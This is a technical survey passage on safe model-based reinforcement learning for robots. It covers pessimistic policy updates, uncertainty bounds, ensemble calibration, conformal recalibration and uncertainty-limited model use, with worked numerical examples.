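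Its main effect is on rare actions. Mani and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the policy draws actions from a normal distribution. With their illustrative shift of 0.1, an action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30% more influence on the update if it turned out badly, and about 24% less if it turned out well. The policy therefore moves away from rare accidents faster than it moves towards rare successes.

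Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing algorithms, including CPO, and tested it on two Safety Gym tasks and two walking tasks, with five seeds each. It improved safety, reward or both in every task. On the walking tasks, it also lowered the cost of the worst episodes. Training for 10 million steps took 100 minutes with SHAPO and 85 without it. Applying SHAPO's idea only to the critic did not make exploration safer and sometimes raised costs, because a critic's training error counts overestimates and underestimates equally.

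The statistical justification is weaker than the results. Mani and colleagues prove that the shifted parameters are the most likely ones for which performance is as bad as a chosen percentile, if uncertainty shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ independent samples. In practice they keep the size of the shift fixed. Their most common setting corresponds to the worst 8% of cases after 10,000 samples, but to an event 14 standard deviations from the mean after a million. Samples from the same episode aren't independent, so the true $n$ is smaller by an unknown amount.

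SHAPO has no optimistic term that encourages unfamiliar actions, and it gives less weight to rare successes. In the warehouse, that would favour Steady over Brisk. The four test tasks reward progress frequently, so they don't show whether SHAPO would find a reward that requires trying something unfamiliar.

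## What happens when the uncertainty estimate is wrong?

The optimistic-pessimistic rule uses the world model's uncertainty to raise both the reward estimate and the cost estimate. An error in the uncertainty therefore harms both estimates, but in different ways.

Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 3 and a familiar route with a reward of 5 and a cost of 1. Its world model predicts a reward of 4 and a cost of 2 for an unfamiliar route through a side corridor, and a reward of 6 and a cost of 2.5 for an unfamiliar route through a loading bay. The correct error bounds are ±2 for both predicted rewards and ±0.8 for both predicted costs. Each cell gives the optimistic reward estimate, then the pessimistic cost estimate.

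| Size of the error bounds | Side corridor | Loading bay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 2.8 | 8, 3.3 (over budget) | Side corridor |
| A quarter of the correct size | 4.5, 2.2 | 6.5, 2.7 | Loading bay |
| Four times the correct size | 12, 5.2 (over budget) | 14, 5.7 (over budget) | Familiar route |

When the bounds are too narrow, pessimism about cost fails to keep the robot out of the loading bay, whose true cost may be 3.3. Optimism about reward also weakens, because the estimate for the side corridor drops to 4.5. If the loading bay were not an option, the robot would stay on its familiar route and learn nothing.

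When the bounds are too wide, the safe set no longer includes either unfamiliar route. The optimistic reward estimate for one corridor is now 12, although the robot can earn at most 6 there. If the corridor's cost were low enough for the safe set, the robot would keep returning until the data brought that estimate below 5.

### Separate confidence levels

Since the two errors do different harm, a designer might want to set separate confidence levels for reward and cost. In theory, this makes little difference. For Gaussian-process models, Vignola and colleagues use error bounds of $\beta$ standard deviations, with

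$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\big(\Gamma + 1 + \ln(m/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can be from the agent's initial model, $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics, $m$ is the number of state variables, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail anywhere. With $B = 3$, $\Gamma = 20$ and $m = 4$, $\beta$ is 10.0 for a failure probability of 10% and 10.7 for 0.1%. Cutting the failure probability a hundredfold widens the bounds by only 6%, so the designer gains little by accepting a higher failure probability for the reward bounds than for the cost bounds.

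Agents with neural networks use much smaller multiples, which designers tune by hand, and the choice of multiple matters more for these agents. ORAC and COX-Q have separate multiples for reward and cost, and SOOPER has separate weights for its penalty and its bonus. LAMBDA takes both estimates from the same five sampled models, although it could take the highest reward from five models and the highest cost from a larger number.

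Separate settings don't help if the underlying estimate is unreliable. COX-Q, for example, can't control its training costs effectively while its critics are inaccurate.

### The highest of five samples

How safe is it to use the highest cost among a few sampled models? Suppose the agent has an exact posterior and a fixed policy. As far as the agent can tell, the true model is one more draw from the posterior. The true cost and the $N$ sampled costs are then $N+1$ draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The true cost therefore exceeds all the sampled ones with probability

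$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

If an agent uses the highest of five independent posterior samples as its cost estimate, the true cost has a one in six chance of exceeding that estimate, even when the posterior is correct. To reduce this chance to 1%, the agent needs 99 samples. If the posterior is a normal distribution, the highest of five samples is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 99 is about 2.5 standard deviations above it.

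The chance that the true cost exceeds LAMBDA's highest sampled cost is at best one in six, because its SWAG samples come from an approximate posterior around a single solution. The chance that the policy goes over budget can be lower, since the highest sampled cost may be well below the budget.

The calculation also assumes that the agent chose the policy before drawing the samples. In practice, the agent uses the samples to search for a policy, which makes the bound worse. Suppose there are 100 candidate policies, each with an independent 50% chance of being over budget. A given policy passes if it is within budget in all five sampled models, which has probability $1/2^5$, or 1 in 32, so there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 100 passes. But a policy that passes still has a 50% chance of being over budget, because the samples contain no new information about the real world.

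The effect is usually weaker for real policies because they resemble each other, but training a neural network involves far more than 100 comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained to maximise predicted return can find and exploit a model's blind spots.

Control engineers have a formula for this problem, which they call the *scenario approach*. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives it as

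$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + n\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of variables that the designer optimises. With this many samples, the solution breaks its constraint with probability at most $\varepsilon$, except in a fraction $\delta$ of cases. If both are 1%, ten variables require about 2,900 samples and a million variables require about 200 million. The formula also assumes a convex problem, in which any mixture of two allowed solutions is allowed too. Neural-network policies don't have this property, and *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) points out that non-convex problems have no such guarantee in advance.

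A simple remedy is to test the finished policy on new samples. The $1/(N+1)$ calculation applies again if the agent does this once, but not if it keeps changing the policy until it passes, because the test is then part of the search. LAMBDA draws new weights for every update, so its policy can't adapt to one set of five. Ensemble members stay the same until the next round of model training, which gives the policy more time to exploit their shared errors.

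Vignola and colleagues' safety proof also avoids the problem by using a very large number of samples. With high probability, at least one sample is close to the true dynamics everywhere, so the guarantee holds for all policies at once, including the one the agent picks after seeing the samples.

### How neural networks estimate uncertainty

The sampling calculation assumed an exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large neural network. LAMBDA approximates it with SWAG, while many other agents train an ensemble of models and measure how much their predictions differ. The models start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders, so their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere.

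Disagreement within an ensemble can miss errors that all its members share. If none of them can represent a slippery floor, they may all predict with high confidence that the robot will stop in time. Curi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that approximate posteriors can have too little variance, which limits exploration. The estimates are of little use for safety before training, so ACTSAFE's image-based experiments began with 200,000 unconstrained steps.

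An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also include noise by mistake. Suppose the five members of an ensemble predict that a robot will move 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres on average, and each predicts random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of the five averages is 0.06, which measures the epistemic uncertainty. If the agent instead measures the spread of one random outcome drawn from each member, it gets about 0.31 on average, five times as much. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) criticises the widespread use of plain ensemble variance because it mixes epistemic uncertainty with noise.

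If the agent mistakes noise for epistemic uncertainty, its uncertainty estimate stays high because noise doesn't shrink as the agent gathers data. An optimistic agent may then keep returning to a noisy part of the room in the hope of a better outcome, while its pessimistic cost estimate for that part stays high and excludes policies that are in fact safe from the safe set. If the agent instead mistakes epistemic uncertainty for noise, it averages over possible outcomes when it should plan for the worst one.

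### Right order, wrong size

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, used 20 separate stretches of recorded walking to test the uncertainty estimates of a released world model for a four-legged robot. The model's designers use disagreement among its five predictors to penalise uncertain predictions during offline training.

The disagreement was good at showing which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error over 100 simulated steps, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But the disagreement was far too small. If a calibrated model's errors follow a normal distribution, 68% of them are within one standard deviation.

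| Simulated steps | Errors within one standard deviation | Factor needed to reach 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |

H-UCRL needs its bounds to be correct only for one step at a time, but even the one-step bounds would be too narrow here. An agent that planned to use two standard deviations would need about 13.

Singh found several causes of the low coverage. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters. At each step of a simulation, the released code also feeds the average of their predictions back to all five, so their disagreement can't build up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

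The model's separate estimate of noise was wrong too. The designers had taken its low value as a sign that the environment was nearly free of noise. In fact, the code trains the network on the squared error of a random draw from its predicted distribution. If the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for an outcome $y$, the expected loss is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is always lowest at $\sigma = 0$. On artificial data with known noise, this loss gave an estimate 22 times too small. The usual likelihood loss, which was in the code but not in use, got the level almost exactly right.

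Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so those data may have included the test episodes. But Singh also trained similar ensembles and tested them on episodes left out of training, where the average one-step error was 3.8 times the spread. For a calibrated model with normal errors, the ratio is 0.8. The study covers one robot with one gait, and Singh didn't train any policies, so we don't know how much harm the narrow bounds would do.

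### When disagreement falls as errors grow

The problem can be worse for world models that learn from images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent state-space models, the type that LAMBDA and ACTSAFE use. They trained models on four simulated control tasks, with five runs each, and used them to simulate 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting points. They measured the true error by taking the same actions in the environment and comparing the positions of the robot's body with those the models predicted.

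The errors grew as the simulations went on. For unfamiliar starting points, the five predictors disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the same level as for familiar ones. Berger and colleagues suggest that the simulations drift towards latent states that are common in the training data. The predictors agree about those states, even though the real robot is in a different state.

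The simulations also overestimated reward, probably because the common states came from a policy that was already doing well. An agent that plans with such a model is too optimistic even before it adds any bonus. Berger and colleagues didn't measure cost, but if the common states are also safe, the model would underestimate cost, and the disagreement wouldn't be large enough to make up for the error. LAMBDA simulates only 15 steps at a time, which should limit the drift.

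In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that disagreement may not even rank errors correctly in unfamiliar situations. Across five image-based models of a running robot, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the robot acted much as it had in the training data. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. This matters because a safe explorer depends on its uncertainty estimate most when it tries something new.

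*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) reports a better result, with well-calibrated uncertainty for video models of robot arms. It attributes this to *proper scoring rules*, losses that a network can minimise only by predicting the true probabilities. The loss that Singh examined isn't one of them. But the video models were tested on data from the same collection as their training data, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated they would be under a new policy.

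Uncertainty estimates often seem to become less reliable in long simulations. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), the calibration error of predicted medical risks generally grew with the number of simulated steps. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends measuring coverage, disagreement and predicted cost at each simulation depth instead of only one step ahead.

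### Recalibration

If the disagreement has the right order but the wrong size, it seems natural to multiply it by a constant. *UNIQ* (2026) points out that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, so a constant that works for one robot may not work for another. *Conformal prediction* is a standard way to find the constant from data:

1. Set aside some transitions that the model didn't train on.
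2. Divide the model's actual error on each one by its stated uncertainty.
3. Sort these ratios and choose one high enough to cover the desired share.
4. Use that ratio as $\beta$.

With 99 transitions and a target of 90%, the agent uses the 90th smallest ratio. If a new transition comes from the same source, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being within the bound. This is the same argument as for the highest of $N$ samples.

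Singh tried this on the walking robot, with a separate constant for each simulation length, fitting the constants on nine episodes and testing them on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation was close to its target. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, it was 84% instead of 95%, because the large errors that a safety bound depends on were more common than in a normal distribution.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose 90% of the data come from a familiar corridor and 10% from a staircase. If the bounds contain the truth 99% of the time in the corridor and 9% of the time on the staircase, the average is 90%. But the safety proofs for the optimistic-pessimistic rule need bounds that hold in both places at once.

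The average also changes when the policy changes. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, demonstrated this with a world model for a robot arm and 192 recorded transitions. They calibrated 90% bounds mostly on small movements, then tested them mostly on large ones, for which the model's errors were greater. They also tested a correction that gives more weight to the calibration data that resemble the new situation. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the weight is

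$$w(s,a) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s)}{p_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $p$ is how often each policy visits the state and $\pi$ is how often it chooses the action there.

| Shift towards large movements | Ordinary coverage | Weighted coverage | Effective number of calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
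| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The model and the robot were the same in every row, so the loss of coverage came only from the change in the robot's behavior. Weighting restored the coverage, but the result depended on fewer and fewer of the samples (last column). When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at five to avoid relying on so few samples, coverage under the strong shift fell to 83.8%.

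The correction works only where the old data and the new policy overlap. If the old policy never took a particular action, the data contain no errors for that action that could be given more weight. Mittal and Gupta's test always had some overlap because they created the shift by resampling the same 192 transitions. A robot that explores a new part of the building may have no overlap with its old data.

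An agent can also recalibrate as it goes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) keeps adjusting its error bounds to new prediction errors so that the long-run failure rate stays near a chosen level. This helps when the dynamics change, but the agent can respond to errors only after making them. As with weak violation counts, a good long-run average can hide a run of early failures.

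### Optimism that fits the model

Recalibration changes the size of the error bounds, but optimism can be unfounded even when each bound is correct. H-UCRL chooses a value for each state variable separately within its error bounds, so it may combine a position and a speed that can't occur together and predict a high reward from the combination.

Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, address this with an algorithm called HOT-GP. It uses a Gaussian process to learn the next state and the reward together, including how they are correlated. For each simulated step, it draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted distribution, then computes the next state that the model would expect given that reward. For a single state variable, this is

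$$\hat s = \mu_s + \rho\, \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_r}\,(\hat r - \mu_r),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward drawn, $\rho$ is the correlation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted means and standard deviations.

Suppose the model predicts that the robot's position will be 1.0 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the correlation between position and reward is 0.8. If the agent draws a reward one standard deviation above its mean, the matching position is 1.16 metres. If the correlation were zero, the position would stay at 1.0 metre whatever reward the agent drew.

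Bayrooti and colleagues also make the agent less optimistic early in training, when its reward estimates are poor. It starts by ignoring only the lowest 10% of the reward distribution, and this share rises steadily to 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the version. This is another reason to set a safe agent's optimism about reward separately from its pessimism about cost, since it needs the most pessimism at the start, when optimism is least reliable.

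In a task where a robot had to visit as many valuable places as possible, HOT-GP learned faster than H-UCRL, even when H-UCRL was given the true reward function. Bayrooti and colleagues suggest that H-UCRL pursued states it couldn't reach. However, they tested a simplified H-UCRL that tries random points in the error bands instead of training a controller to find the best ones. This simplification may explain part of the difference.

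Learning the correlation mattered in their ablation. Simulating five steps at a time instead of one worsened the results, which they attribute to accumulating model errors. In a large maze with rare rewards, the most optimistic version did best, but in a simple maze HOT-GP did no better than greedy planning.

HOT-GP has no cost constraint. Adapting it to draw high costs with matching states wouldn't make a policy safe, because a random draw isn't an upper bound on the cost.

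### Using uncertainty only to limit the model

An agent can also use uncertainty without adding any margin to its estimates. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, used it only to decide how far to rely on the world model. Their algorithm, CMBPO, trains a policy with CPO on a mixture of real and simulated data. It measures how much the predictions of an ensemble differ and applies two limits:

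- A simulated trajectory ends when its accumulated disagreement reaches a limit.
- If the average disagreement is too high, the agent adds more real data to the mixture. When disagreement is 0.5 and the limit is 0.4, for example, at least 20% of the data must be real.

Zanger and colleagues set both limits from the ensemble's disagreement at the start of training. If the ensemble understates its uncertainty by a constant factor, the limits shrink by the same factor and the algorithm behaves the same. CMBPO therefore depends mainly on the ranking of the uncertainties, which Singh found to be much more reliable than their size. It would still fail if disagreement shrank while errors grew, as in Berger and colleagues' simulations, because the trajectories would continue for too long.

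On three simulated running tasks, CMBPO reached about the same reward as algorithms without a world model, using 10 to 20 times less data. It kept to the cost limit slightly less consistently during training, but its total cost was lower because training was much shorter. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run between walls it could knock over. CMBPO accumulated a cost of about 18,000 before it had a good policy within the limit, compared with at least 385,000 for the other algorithms.

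Adapting the simulation length clearly helped, but the benefit of adapting the data mixture was uncertain. Preliminary tests in Safety Gym went badly, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to hidden parts of the state and strong correlations between state variables.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) also restricts where the agent may rely on its ensemble, by computing safe plans only within a "certain set" of states and actions. Its safety argument assumes that the model's predictions are unbiased in that set, so an error that all the ensemble members share could still make an unsafe plan look safe.
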